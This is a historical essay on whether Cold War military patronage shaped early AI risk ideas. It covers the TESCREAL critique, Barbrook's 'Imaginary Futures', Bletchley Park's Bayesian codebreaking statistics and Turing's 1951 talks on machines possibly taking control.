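# Cold War military patronage and the origins of AI risk thought

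## Where AI risk thinking came from, and how to test a sponsor's influence

AI risk thought is the body of argument about whether machines more capable than people could escape human control, and what would follow if they did. Three mathematicians wrote its best-known early texts. Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in 1936, spoke in 1951 about machines taking control. Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) founded cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines, and by 1960 was warning that people might fail to stop a machine they had given the wrong purpose. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", the runaway growth that would follow once machines could design better machines.

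During the Second World War, Turing and Good broke German ciphers at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking centre, and Wiener worked on a device to help anti-aircraft gunners hit moving planes. After the war, the US armed forces paid for a large share of early computing research. Military patronage is support of this kind from armed forces, intelligence agencies or defence ministries, whether as wages, contracts, grants or machines.

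Some critics of AI risk today argue that the warnings reflect the outlook of Silicon Valley. Defenders answer that Turing, Good and Wiener gave such warnings decades earlier, in Britain and at MIT. But those men also had sponsors, who may have influenced their views.

### Silicon Valley as the suspect

Ideology critique, which has Marxist roots, attacks a set of ideas by showing whose interests or worldview it expresses and serves. *The Californian Ideology* (Barbrook and Cameron, 1995) applied this method to the computer industry. Richard Barbrook later discussed with Schneider, in *Polemic Becomes Canon* (2023), how Marx and Engels's *The German Ideology* had inspired the essay.

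Barbrook and Cameron, two British media scholars, described a faith, shared by San Francisco bohemians and high-tech entrepreneurs, that information technology would set individuals free. Former hippies and free-market conservatives could agree on this because nobody looked too closely at what kind of freedom it would be, or at the poverty and racism on California's own streets. The essay's main target was optimism about the internet, but it also criticized the "post-human" philosophers of the West Coast's "Extropian cult", a small movement that hoped technology would carry people past their biological limits. Schneider (2025), in *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology Is Alive and Well*, recommended the essay to anyone surprised to see technology executives line up behind Donald Trump at his 2025 inauguration.

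The Extropians reappear in a newer critique that directly addresses AI risk. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies that they see behind the pursuit of superhuman AI. In *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, published in Truthdig, Torres describes transhumanism, the plan to re-engineer the human species, as the backbone of the group. Extropianism was the first organised transhumanist movement, singularitarianism adds the expectation of an abrupt technological take-off, and cosmism extends the programme to outer space. Rationalism is the community that grew up around the website LessWrong and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Effective Altruism tries to do the most good by calculation, and longtermism concludes from such calculations that the far future matters most. Torres dates the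 group of ideologies from the late 1980s.

Torres argues that warnings about superhuman AI were a by-product of enthusiasm for it. In this account, believers first wanted it because it would bring utopia, and then some of them began to fear that it would destroy humanity and the utopia together. "Doomers" and "accelerationists" want the same utopia but disagree about how likely catastrophe is. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Torres, Gebru added that this outlook suits billionaires, because they are expected to rescue humanity from a distant catastrophe but not to give up their wealth or change how they treat workers.

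Gebru and Torres trace the drive towards artificial general intelligence back beyond California to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century, rather than to the armed forces. In their paper, which is summarised in *The TESCREAL Bundle* from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they also accuse those building it of using the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Torres makes the connection to eugenics through transhumanism, whose early advocates included the biologist Julian Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

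Ozy Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants that the label can help outsiders notice assumptions that Silicon Valley's rival factions share. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all, when many effective altruists accept the case for worrying about AI and reject transhumanism. Brennan also thinks the dispute is mostly about facts, because people who expect AI to threaten extinction within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change, and others won't, whatever they believe about future generations.

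### The reply from older history

Another answer to the critique is that the worry is older than the ideology. Defenders can cite Torres's own definition of singularitarianism, which relies on the "intelligence explosion", an idea Good had published more than twenty years before the late 1980s.

Parts of this reply appear in several works, some written before the TESCREAL label existed. The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the danger lies in deploying an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, with results that may be unpredictable and irreversible. He added that Wiener had stated this problem clearly in 1960 and that nobody had solved it since. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) began their history of the field, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic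 Discipline*, with Turing. Pessimists Archive gave Wiener the title of *The Original AI Doomer* in its piece of that name.

Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline starts even earlier, in 1863, with "Darwin among the Machines", in which the English writer Samuel Butler feared that machines would supplant humanity and recommended giving them up. Muehlhauser was wary of crediting the ideas to a few great men. He thought they grew and changed over many decades as they passed from one person to another.

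The reply refutes the claim that Silicon Valley invented the worry. It is much weaker against a claim about who promoted it, because an old idea can owe its present fame to new backers. Torres and Gebru are largely concerned with why companies are racing to build such machines now and why the fears get attention, so a defender needs more than dates to answer them.

### The military as the suspect

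The older history also gives critics a new target, the military. Turing and Good had worked at Bletchley Park, and Wiener on a weapons project at MIT. Critics can also point to the RAND Corporation, the think tank where strategists planned for nuclear war. According to this military-roots argument, the ideology critique still applies when AI risk thinking is traced to these institutions, with the military in Silicon Valley's place.

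No one appears to have made the full argument in print. Among recent essays, Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* comes closest. It traces the superintelligence story to the combination of Cold War strategy and computational theory in the 1950s, with RAND as its main example, and treats the prophecy as a bid for power more than a warning about machines. This account has the right elements, a military origin and an ideological function. But Turing, Good and Wiener were not among RAND's nuclear strategists, so a case against the strategists doesn't automatically apply to them.

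*Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), by the artist and scholar Dejan Grba, covers the relevant people. Grba traces the idea of runaway AI from the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann, who considered and rejected it in the mid-1940s, to Good, whom Grba introduces as Turing's fellow codebreaker, and then to the prophets of the technological singularity. But Grba criticizes techno-utopian philosophy and the technology industry's money, and uses Bletchley Park only to identify Good.

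The extended work closest to the military-roots argument is therefore a 2007 book by one of the two scholars who named the Californian ideology.

### Barbrook's "Imaginary Futures"

Barbrook visited the 1964 New York World's Fair when he was seven. His family was on its way to Boston, where his father was to spend a year at MIT on an exchange that US intelligence services paid for. Decades later, he noticed that technology enthusiasts in the 2000s were still promising the same future as the fair had, with thinking machines a generation away. In *Imaginary Futures*, Barbrook (2007) set out to explain why the forecast never changed.

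He first argues that the fair's star exhibits had military origins that were hidden from visitors. Governments had paid for the space rockets, nuclear reactors and mainframe computers in order to fight the Cold War. ENIAC, the first American computer to become famous, calculated artillery tables and the explosive power of nuclear bombs. IBM named its 701 machine of 1952 the Defense Calculator, and only the armed forces and their suppliers bought it. A year later the company won the contract for the computers of SAGE, the network that would track Soviet bombers. This history didn't suit a family outing, so IBM presented its mainframes as ancestors of the sentient machines to come, and left out the one it had recently sold to the Air Force for guiding nuclear missiles.

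Barbrook thinks university researchers needed the same comfort. What he calls a "self-congratulatory cover story" let a computer scientist who programmed war games for the Pentagon think of the job as a step towards artificial intelligence.

Von Neumann links the cover story to the theory. The Macy conferences, which began in 1946, brought natural and social scientists together in search of a common language, and Wiener became their leading theorist. He then turned against military research, embarrassing the people who had promoted him. Von Neumann, who had helped to build the atomic bomb and favoured a pre-emptive strike on the Soviet Union, had no such scruples. By the time of the first conference, his team was already building a computer for the US Navy. He adopted the vocabulary of feedback to argue that brains and computers were the same kind of thing, so a machine with enough valves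 would begin to think. By the early 1950s, Barbrook writes, von Neumann had created "cybernetics without Wiener", and the military gave him large sums to pursue it.

Wiener's later books, by contrast, compared intelligent machines to the genies of the *Thousand and One Nights*, which people summon and then cannot control. He came to see the attempt to build such machines as a distraction from social justice and peace. In his sympathetic review, *Up for Grabs*, John Barker (2008) thought that rescuing Wiener's reputation was the book's major task, and he cast von Neumann as its first villain.

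The military-roots argument depends on the warnings having served the sponsor's interests. In Barbrook's history, however, the promise of thinking machines served the sponsors' interests, and they were glad to replace the dissident who warned against such machines. If Barbrook is right, military money is a root of AI optimism more than of AI warnings.

Barbrook's account deserves some caution. Much of it is inferred from the usefulness of AI's promise to the Pentagon and IBM, which he treats as the explanation for its success. A memo or contract showing that either had asked for that promise would be much stronger evidence. His portrait of von Neumann is also too simple. In *The Computer and the Brain*, his unfinished last book, von Neumann discussed the differences between computers and brains at length, as well as the similarities. Barker found that Barbrook exaggerated the influence of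 some of his other villains, the Cold War intellectuals, for polemical effect.

Turing is the hardest person to place in a history that sorts people into loyal prophets and dissident critics. Barbrook calls him the first prophet of artificial intelligence and cites two talks from 1951 as evidence. Those talks also contain his remarks about machines gaining the upper hand, so he was both an optimist about the technology and someone who warned about it.

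A determined critic could still rescue something. The optimist and the alarmist both assume that machines can become very intelligent, just as Torres's accelerationists and doomers share a dream. If military money made that assumption respectable, then the warnings benefited from it too, even when the military disliked them. This is the most promising version of the military-roots argument, and Barbrook's evidence does support it up to a point. What he cannot show is that the money created the assumption. On his own telling, Turing published the design of the universal machine in 1936, before the war work began, and Charles Babbage was already speaking of his calculating engines as "thinking" in Victorian England. (Babbage had a government grant, and Barbrook connects it with the needs of the Royal Navy. A critic may make of that what he likes.)

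Barbrook also assumed the forecast was false. He wrote that ordinary experience with computers had exposed artificial intelligence as "a contradiction in terms", so people's continued belief in the forecast seemed to need a hidden explanation. Events since then have made that judgment outdated. People may keep believing a forecast because it serves somebody's interests or because it is coming true.

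Barbrook and Cameron had already discussed military spending in their 1995 essay, but to mock Californians who credited the free market with everything. They pointed out that Washington had spent billions of tax dollars on planes, missiles, electronics and nuclear bombs from Californian companies. The defence budget had directly or indirectly subsidised one generation of computers after another, and the internet had depended almost entirely on federal money for its first twenty years. Yet the industry built with defence money had a libertarian creed with no place for the state, assembled partly by veterans of a counterculture that had opposed the Vietnam War. This example should discourage anyone from inferring people's ideas from their funding.

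### What historians have made of military money

Historians of American science had already argued about a similar question in physics. In 1987 Paul Forman of the Smithsonian Institution published "Behind Quantum Electronics", an article on physics and national security between 1940 and 1960. Everyone agreed that military money had made American physics bigger. Forman argued that it had also changed the field's direction, towards techniques and devices that the armed forces could use. He thought physicists were fooling themselves when they believed they were using the money to follow their own curiosity. His main case was the research that led to the maser, the forerunner of the laser. Charles Townes of Columbia University had the idea for the maser in 1951, while chairing a Navy committee on generating very short radio waves, and the armed services paid for his laboratory.

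Daniel Kevles, a historian at the California Institute of Technology, replied in 1990 with "Cold War and Hot Physics". He argued that to say money diverted physics, one has to know where physics would have gone without it, and there is no undisturbed physics to compare. For Kevles, the physics of the 1950s was simply what physicists did at the time. He also held that physicists had helped to build the system that paid them, so they were not innocents led astray by the state.

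In *The Closed World* (1996), his history of computers and Cold War politics, Paul Edwards called this two-way influence "mutual orientation". Researchers imagined military uses for the work they wanted to do, the armed forces learned from those proposals what they might want, and each side adjusted to the other. In Edwards's best example, Whirlwind, it would be hard to say which side led. The MIT project began during the war as a flight simulator for the Navy, but its leader, Jay Forrester, became more interested in building a fast general-purpose computer. As the Navy grew tired of the cost, he and his colleagues listed military jobs that such a machine could do. The Soviet atomic test of 1949 then made air defence urgent, the Air Force took an interest, and Whirlwind became the starting point for SAGE.

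None of these historians was writing about warnings of machine takeover, and their arguments apply to such warnings imperfectly. Forman's argument concerns a whole field, where a funder can shift the balance of topics without pressuring any one scientist, so it is harder to apply to a lecture or essay by one man. It also concerns what people chose to study, and gives no reason to doubt that inventions such as the maser work.

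Kevles's objection means that we can't judge whether a sponsor distorted people's thinking without some idea of what people thought when the sponsor was absent. Edwards's account means that a good match between an idea and a sponsor's wishes proves little about who influenced whom.

### Routes, mechanism and framing

A sponsor can affect an idea by four routes, and they leave different traces.

A sponsor's most obvious influence is money. It buys time and equipment, keeps some lines of work going while others end, and can amplify an existing idea. Barbrook's account of von Neumann is an example. A sponsor also sets problems, which can shape a researcher's thinking long after the funding ends. Wiener needed to predict where an aircraft would be when the shell arrived, and Barbrook traces the general theory of feedback to that task.

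Secrecy rules delay publication, remove the best examples and hide who did what. The machines at Bletchley Park stayed secret until the 1970s, so a codebreaker who wrote about intelligent machines before then had to leave out the most impressive ones he had seen. This can mislead historians, because a text may look free of military influence when its author was only keeping a promise of secrecy.

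The strategic outlook of the time is the hardest influence to trace, since anyone who lived through the 1950s knew about the arms race and the bomb and could absorb that outlook without military funding. It has outlasted the Cold War. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Today’s AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), traced the comparison with nuclear war to an early Cold War analogy and warned that it could bring back the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

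That criticism leaves much of the warning untouched, because a warning's mechanism is separate from its framing. The mechanism is the causal claim about why machines might escape control, such as Dafoe's sentence about an optimiser more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. The framing is everything that gives the claim its urgency, examples and advice, including comparisons with nuclear war and the longtermist's count of trillions of unborn people. A reader who rejects both the comparison and the count still has to decide whether the optimiser would be controllable.

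The distinction between a warning's rhetoric and its reasoning isn't always clear, since an analogy sometimes supports the argument. But it is clear enough to prevent a common mistake, in which a critic finds the Cold War in the rhetoric and concludes that the Cold War produced the reasoning. Even if it did, rejecting the reasoning merely because of its origin would be the genetic fallacy.

### Four questions for each case

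With a baseline in mind, one can put the same questions to Turing, to Good, to Wiener and to the strategists at RAND:

1. Did the idea predate the money?
2. Did people without military funding hold it?
3. Did it suit the sponsor?
4. Does the text carry marks of the work?

When Butler wrote his article in 1863, he was farming sheep in New Zealand and had no military funding. The article shows that fear of machine rule could arise without such funding. But Butler argued that machines were evolving faster than their makers, while Wiener warned about a machine that faithfully pursues a badly chosen purpose, so the article's early date doesn't settle where Wiener's idea came from. A comparison needs to match specific mechanisms, because with looser matching almost any modern idea would appear to have a Victorian precursor.

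A second check is whether people without military funding reached the same idea independently. Ideas can also pass from unfunded thinkers to funded ones. Wiener opened his 1959 address to the American Association for the Advancement of Science with Butler's predictions, according to Pessimists Archive, so one of his acknowledged sources had nothing to do with the Pentagon. Agreement among unfunded thinkers is much weaker evidence against the influence of the strategic outlook, because that outlook reached everybody.

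Whether an idea suited the sponsor depends heavily on the advice that came with it. The same mechanism can support either "Stop building these machines", which is of little use to an air force that has just ordered some, or "Build them before the Russians do", which is very useful to it. The researchers Edwards describes presented their work in whatever terms would keep the money coming, so a sentence in a grant proposal is poor evidence of what its author believed. Unwelcome advice is better evidence, because someone who gives it is probably not trying to please the sponsor.

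Marks in the text are the most direct evidence of the four, and sometimes they are clear without archival research. In a discussion that Barbrook quotes, the psychologist Warren McCulloch asked von Neumann about designing computers that could replace their own parts after damage in an air raid. It is harder to decide what a mark shows. Barker illustrated this with the biologist John Sulston, who fought to keep the human genome public property for openly moral reasons. Sulston's motives shaped the campaign but didn't change the genome. Likewise, an air raid in an example is a mark on the framing. A mark on the mechanism would be a step in the reasoning that works only for someone who already shares the sponsor's assumptions.

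## Bletchley Park's statistics: war work that did shape published ideas

Codebreaking at Bletchley Park clearly shaped some of the ideas that Good later published. These ideas concern statistics rather than intelligent machines, but the evidence for the influence is unusually complete, so the other cases can be judged against this one. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell 2023) reconstructs the influence from declassified reports, Good's publications and his recollections.

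### How a pure mathematician became a Bayesian

Good finished his doctorate at Cambridge in 1941 without doing any graduate work in statistics. His supervisors, G. H. Hardy and A. S. Besicovitch, were pure mathematicians. Yet by 1950 he had published a book defending Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian gives a theory a probability before seeing the evidence and revises it as evidence comes in. Few statisticians worked this way at the time, because R. A. Fisher and Jerzy Neyman, two leading statisticians, had attacked the approach. Zabell argues that Good adopted it anyway because he had seen it work every day on German ciphers.

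Good arrived at Bletchley Park in May 1941 and joined Hut 8, the section under Turing that attacked the German navy's version of the Enigma cipher machine. Enigma scrambled each letter through three rotating wheels. The German army and air force picked their three from a set of five, which allowed 60 orders, but the navy picked from eight, which allowed 336. Bletchley's Bombes, the electromechanical machines that tested settings, took about twenty minutes for each order, so one Bombe would have needed 112 hours to try them all.

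Turing had therefore invented Banburismus, a paper-and-pencil method that could, in favourable cases, identify the right-hand wheel and cut the 336 orders to 42. It required pairs of messages with stretches that the machine had enciphered at identical settings. To find them, the staff slid one message along another and counted the places where the letters matched. Random letters match about once in 26 places, but two stretches of naval German enciphered at the same settings match about once in 17, because some letters are more common than others. Enigma messages had at most about 200 letters, too few for this difference to be obvious, so the codebreakers needed an accurate way to add up weak clues.

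### Factors and decibans

Turing explained his solution in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography* (2015), a wartime paper for newcomers that took about seventy years to reach the public. What he called the "factor principle" is a form of Bayes' theorem:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (probability of the evidence if the theory is true ÷ probability of the evidence if the theory is false)

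Statisticians now call the ratio in brackets the Bayes factor. *Bayes at Bletchley Park* (Simpson, 2010) works out its values for Enigma. A matching letter has a probability of 1/17 if the two messages are correctly aligned and 1/26 if they aren't, so each match multiplies the odds that the alignment is correct by 26/17, or about 1.53. Each mismatch multiplies them by 0.979.

Multiplying long strings of such numbers by hand is slow, so Turing used logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. His unit was the deciban, and a factor's value in decibans is ten times its base-10 logarithm. Suppose ten independent clues each favour a setting by 1.5 to 1, too little to convince anybody alone. Each adds 10 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 1.76 decibans. The total is 17.6 decibans, which multiplies the odds by about 58.

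Whether a factor of 58 is enough depends on the starting odds. A pair of messages could be lined up in 50 ways, so the odds against any one alignment started at 49 to 1, and a factor of 58 would make it only slightly more likely than not. Simpson gives the example of a 32-letter overlap with seven matches. Chance alone would produce one or two, but the factor is only 11.5, which leaves the odds at 4.3 to 1 against.

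The staff were recording decibans to one decimal place. Good soon calculated that rounding to the nearest half-deciban would lose little evidence, and he proposed the change so that most scores would be single digits. In Banks (1996), *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, he estimated that this had saved half the time spent on Banburismus. He also remembered asking Turing, "Isn't this really Bayes' theorem?", to which Turing answered, "I suppose so."

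In 1943 Good moved to the Newmanry, the section under the mathematician Max Newman that used the Colossus computer against Tunny, a teleprinter cipher for high-level army messages. Using decibans corrected a mistake the staff had been making. To set two of the cipher machine's wheels, they scored 1,271 possible settings and looked for one that stood out. A wrong setting would reach a certain high score by luck only once in 30,000 trials, so they divided 30,000 by 1,271 and took the odds that a setting with that score was correct to be about 23 to 1.

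The section's internal history, which Good helped write in 1945, put the true odds nearer 3 to 1. Zabell checked this with a simulation and got 2.97. The staff had considered how rarely a wrong setting would score so well, but not how often the right one would produce that score, and a Bayes factor depends on both. In the Newmanry, overconfidence meant spending hours on a message that had been set up wrongly.

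### Estimating the chance of something never seen

Turing's other main contribution dealt with rare events. For each message, a German naval operator chose a three-letter group, or trigram, from a book listing all 17,576 of them, and disguised it with one of nine tables. The codebreakers knew the tables but had to work out which one was in use. Operators liked trigrams from the tops of pages, so the right table was probably the one that turned the day's disguised groups back into popular trigrams. To apply this test, the codebreakers had to estimate how popular each trigram was, but most had appeared in past messages only once or never.

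The obvious estimate for a trigram seen *r* times in a sample of *N* is *r*/*N*. This is too high for most rare trigrams in the sample, some of which got there by luck, and it gives no chance at all to those that haven't appeared yet. Turing's estimate also uses the number of different trigrams that have appeared exactly *r* times, written *n*(*r*):

(*r* + 1)/*N* × *n*(*r* + 1)/*n*(*r*)

Suppose a sample of 20 trigrams contains twelve that appear once and four that appear twice. The obvious estimate of the probability of any one of the twelve is 1/20, or 5%. Turing's estimate is 2/20 × 4/12, or about 3.3%, which leaves more probability for trigrams not yet seen. In *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, Good (1953) showed that the next observation has a roughly *n*(1)/*N* chance of being new, where *n*(1) is the number of trigrams seen once and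 *N* is the sample size. Here that chance is 12/20, or 60%.

The formula fails on an example this small. No trigram appeared three times, so those that appeared twice get an absurd estimate of zero. Good smoothed the counts before applying the formula, and much of his paper explains how. Statisticians now call the result the Turing–Good estimator.

Turing's attack on the tables weakened as operators crossed out the popular trigrams they had used. One night Good noticed that the supposedly random letters they added to each group weren't random either, and that about twenty messages were enough to identify the table. Hut 8 adopted this as its regular method.

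### From secret reports to journals

Good drafted *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* in 1946 and published it in 1950. One chapter covers the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which he called the weight of evidence. He credited Turing, but he had to be careful in describing the unit, the deciban. Its name came from Banbury, the town where printers produced the sheets for Banburismus. Good wrote instead that Turing had suggested borrowing bels and decibels from acoustics.

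By contrast, Good could write freely about sequential analysis, in which an investigator adds up evidence as it arrives and stops once the total passes a threshold. Turing had used it in Banburismus, but Abraham Wald and George Barnard had independently invented it during the war and had already published. Good added only that the technique was "clearly not restricted to the quality control of goods".

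The disguise was more thorough in 1953, when a reader could have followed Good's whole argument without suspecting that it had anything to do with ciphers. He presented Turing's estimator as a way to study animal species, and mentioned literary vocabulary, accident proneness and chess openings as other uses. He thanked Turing for suggesting the formula "several years ago". *Biometrika* normally printed an author's employer but left out Good's, which was GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency that succeeded Bletchley Park.

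Another wartime technique reached biology. Turing used the sum of the squared letter frequencies, which he called the repeat rate, to measure how often two letters would match. Edward Simpson, who led a Bletchley team working on a Japanese naval cipher, later published an index of diversity based on the same quantity. Good wrote in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) that he and Simpson both got the idea from Turing, though others had used it before the war.

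In 1974, Britain partly lifted its ban on discussing the wartime codebreaking. Good first spoke publicly about Bletchley in a lecture in April 1976, and the Cabinet Office cleared the written version that June. In it he described the computers but left out the codebreaking methods, because nobody had told him he could mention them. Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament, records the Foreign Secretary David Owen's answer to veterans who wanted to know how their promises of "reticence" now applied. In Hansard (1979), the Prime Minister repeated the rule that former staff could disclose only what was in the records already released.

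Good's 1979 article shows what it was like to write under this rule. He listed Turing's statistical ideas and referred to "an important classified process called Banburismus" without explaining it. Zabell recognised the list as the sequence of steps in the attack on Enigma. Good first revealed in 2000 how the estimator had helped with the trigrams.

He had reason to be cautious. Gordon Welchman, who had run the section that attacked army and air force Enigma, published a detailed memoir in 1982 without submitting it for review. Welchman lost his security clearance and was forbidden to speak to the press.

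The methods stayed useful, which helps to explain the delay. *Bayes Marches On*, an article from the US National Security Agency (NSA), credits Bayes factors with a major part in much of the agency's successful codebreaking. GCHQ did not release Turing's paper for newcomers until 2012, when one of its mathematicians said GCHQ had finally "squeezed the juice" out of it, according to The Aperiodical's *Alan Turing papers on code breaking released by GCHQ* (2012).

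Secrecy was only one cause of the delay. Turing was busy with computers after the war, and Good waited to publish the statistics until it was clear that Turing wouldn't. But secrecy did deprive Good of his best argument for Bayesian methods. At a conference in 1971, Zabell heard an audience member attack them in front of Good as theory with no practical use. Good knew of a very large practical use but couldn't mention it.

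Even so, the formula Good published in 1953, which he applied to animals, is the same one Turing had devised for trigrams.

### Why the influence is certain

Declassified documents show that the war work came before the published ideas. Turing's paper already contains the factor principle and the deciban. The National Archives dates it to between April 1941 and April 1942, years before Good drafted his book, because an example about Hitler's life expectancy describes him as "now of age 52". Hugh Alexander, who succeeded Turing as head of Hut 8, wrote in his secret history of 1945 that Good had done much of the hut's most valuable statistical work. Alexander was recording how the German navy's ciphers had been broken and had no stake in the later history of statistics.

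The techniques also match in detail. In *A List of Properties of Bayes-Turing Factors*, written for the NSA's technical journal in 1965, Good said which of fourteen theorems were Turing's and which were his own, with page references to his 1950 book. The NSA released the article in 2011, after an appeal. Good's public acknowledgements fit this record, but on their own they would show only that he had learned something from Turing. The documents also show what he learned and what he used it for.

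Bayesian statistics existed before Bletchley. Good told Banks that he had already read John Maynard Keynes on probability and some of the work of Harold Jeffreys, who had published the theorem behind the Bayes factor. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had described the logarithm of the factor in 1878 and called it the weight of evidence. So Good might have become a Bayesian without the war. As Kevles pointed out about physics, nobody can observe the career that didn't happen. But Good's doctoral research was on sets of continued fractions, and it's hard to see how that would have led him to decibans or to Turing's estimator.

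The military origin gives no reason to doubt the results. Good's proof of the estimator assumes random sampling from a population, and anyone can check it without knowing who employed him. If anything, the sponsor's interest is a reason to trust the method, because Hut 8 needed to read the messages and a bad estimate would have made that harder. Warnings about future machines can't be tested this way, so the reasoning behind them needs more scrutiny, whoever paid for it.

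To show that war work shaped those warnings as it shaped Good's statistics, a critic would need to match a step in a warning to something its author did for the military. Showing that the subject came up at Bletchley isn't enough. Good recalled discussing machine intelligence and automatic chess with Turing there, but he mentioned it when Banks asked about intellectual and social life, along with playing Go and going to dances. A defender can't rule out military influence just by showing that a warning doesn't mention military work, because Good's 1953 paper looks entirely civilian even though his war work shaped it.

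## Alan Turing's 1951 remarks on machines taking control

In 1951 Turing told British audiences that machines might come to think better than people do, and that people should then expect them to take control. The evidence of military influence is weaker for this warning than for Good's statistics. No declassified report shows Turing developing the warning at Bletchley Park, so the case for military influence depends on two short talks, the papers that led up to them, and the records of who employed him.

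### What Turing said

On 15 May 1951 the BBC broadcast Turing's *Can digital computers think?* (1951) on the Third Programme, its radio service for serious music, literature and ideas. The talk was the third of five by British computer pioneers, and the BBC repeated it on 3 July. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, puts the Third Programme's usual audience at about 90,000. An unusually large share were academics and artists, though a 1949 survey classed 35% of listeners as working class.

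Turing began with the universal machine, a digital computer that can imitate any other calculating machine if it has the right programme. He reasoned that if brains are also a kind of machine, a computer could be made to behave like a brain. He admitted that he didn't know how to write the programme, but he expected the process to resemble teaching. Douglas Hartree, who had opened the series, had cited the Victorian mathematician Ada Lovelace's view that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing replied that a machine does carry out our orders, but that we may not know what they will lead to. He thought that by the end of the century a machine could probably answer typed questions so well that it would be very hard to tell from a person.

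Gonçalves (2023), in *Irony with a Point*, treats the next passage as the climax of the talk. Turing said that a machine that can think might think more intelligently than we do. Even if people could keep such machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", humanity would still feel humbled. Pigs or rats could in theory overtake us too, he said, but nobody worries about that because it would take millions of years. He considered the danger from machines closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote" and a possible cause of anxiety.

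The remark about machines taking control comes from another talk of about the same date, Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. According to Copeland (2004) in *The Essential Turing*, Turing gave the talk on *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme made in Manchester by the BBC's Home Service, in which a panel replied to a guest speaker. The regular panellists included Max Newman and Peter Hilton, two of Turing's former colleagues at Bletchley.

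Most of the talk describes a machine that learns. It would keep a record of everything it had said, heard and played, indexed so that it could find past situations like the present one and check how its choices had turned out. A schoolmaster who knew nothing about its inner workings would teach it, using two keys that stood for pleasure and pain. At first it would follow some crude rule, such as taking the action that had succeeded most often. Much later it would probably investigate for itself how to choose, and might find a far better rule.

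Turing then asked his listeners to assume that such machines were possible. He expected opposition from religious people and from intellectuals who feared for their jobs. He thought the intellectuals would be mistaken, because they would have plenty to do keeping up with the machines. Turing argued that once machines had begun to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he said, citing Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872).

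Turing gave reasons for expecting machines to become cleverer than people, but none for expecting cleverer machines to take control. He relied on Butler for that step. He gave no advice in either passage about stopping or slowing the research.

### Who paid for Turing's work after 1945

Turing joined the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), a civil government laboratory in London, on 1 October 1945 to design the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), which he estimated would cost £11,200 to build. The project had a minor earlier link to military work. John Womersley, who recruited Turing, had been doing ballistics work at Woolwich in 1938 when he bought a switch and some relays with petty cash, hoping to experiment with a "Turing machine" in his spare time. His ballistics work soon left him no time for it.

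The NPL also paid for the 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", in which Turing first set out at length how a machine might learn. He wrote it after a year's leave in Cambridge, during which he chose to take only half his salary. The laboratory's director, Sir Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, explained that the leave would let Turing find out whether a machine could learn by experience. Darwin called the report a "schoolboy's essay", unsuitable for publication, and it did not appear in print until 1968.

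In May 1948 Turing moved to the University of Manchester as deputy director of its Computing Machine Laboratory. According to Copeland, his whole salary came from another civil source, a Royal Society grant that Newman held for developing a computer.

Military money reached Turing mainly through the computer he used. In 1948 the Ministry of Supply, which bought equipment for the armed forces, contracted the Manchester firm Ferranti to build a full-sized version of the University of Manchester's prototype. The Ferranti Mark I arrived in February 1951, three months before the Third Programme talk. Jones notes that the Manchester computer was available to Britain's first atomic bomb project as well as to Turing. But Turing used the new machine largely to model biological growth, and he had written his report on machine intelligence before Ferranti built it.

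Turing also consulted for GCHQ until he lost his security clearance because of his 1952 conviction for homosexual acts. Little about this work is public, so nobody can rule out that it touched on machine intelligence.

The armed forces also benefited later from the ACE. Two engineers who had helped to build Colossus based a computer called MOSAIC on Turing's 1946 design, and it calculated the paths of aircraft from radar data for Britain's air defences. The engineers worked without Turing, and MOSAIC first ran in 1952 or early 1953, after both talks.

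So civil bodies paid for the time Turing spent writing about thinking machines, but they did not want the predictions he made. In November 1946 Darwin assured readers of *The Times* that the new machines would imitate only the brain's unconscious, automatic part and would "in no way replace thought". At about the same time, Turing wrote to the psychiatrist Ross Ashby that he cared more about modelling the brain than about practical computing.

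In June 1949 Turing told *The Times* that he saw no reason why a machine should not eventually compete with the human intellect in any field, including sonnets. Newman regretted the fuss and tried to calm it by writing to the *British Medical Journal*, suggesting that the most promising work would be within mathematics. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges writes in the Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *The Turing Test, 1950* that finding out whether a machine could think for itself was "in no way the official purpose" of the Manchester laboratory. Such predictions may have been useful to the Pentagon and IBM, as Barbrook argues, but they embarrassed Turing's employers.

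### From codebreaking to search

Besides funding research, the military can influence it by supplying problems, as codebreaking had already done for Turing. He was considering machine intelligence by 1941. Donald Michie, a young codebreaker who later founded a department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh, told Copeland that Turing had circulated a typed paper on the subject among his Bletchley colleagues. The paper is lost, but Copeland thinks it probably dealt with mechanical problem-solving and learning from experience, because Turing often talked about both during the war. Michie and Good both remembered discussing mechanical chess with Turing.

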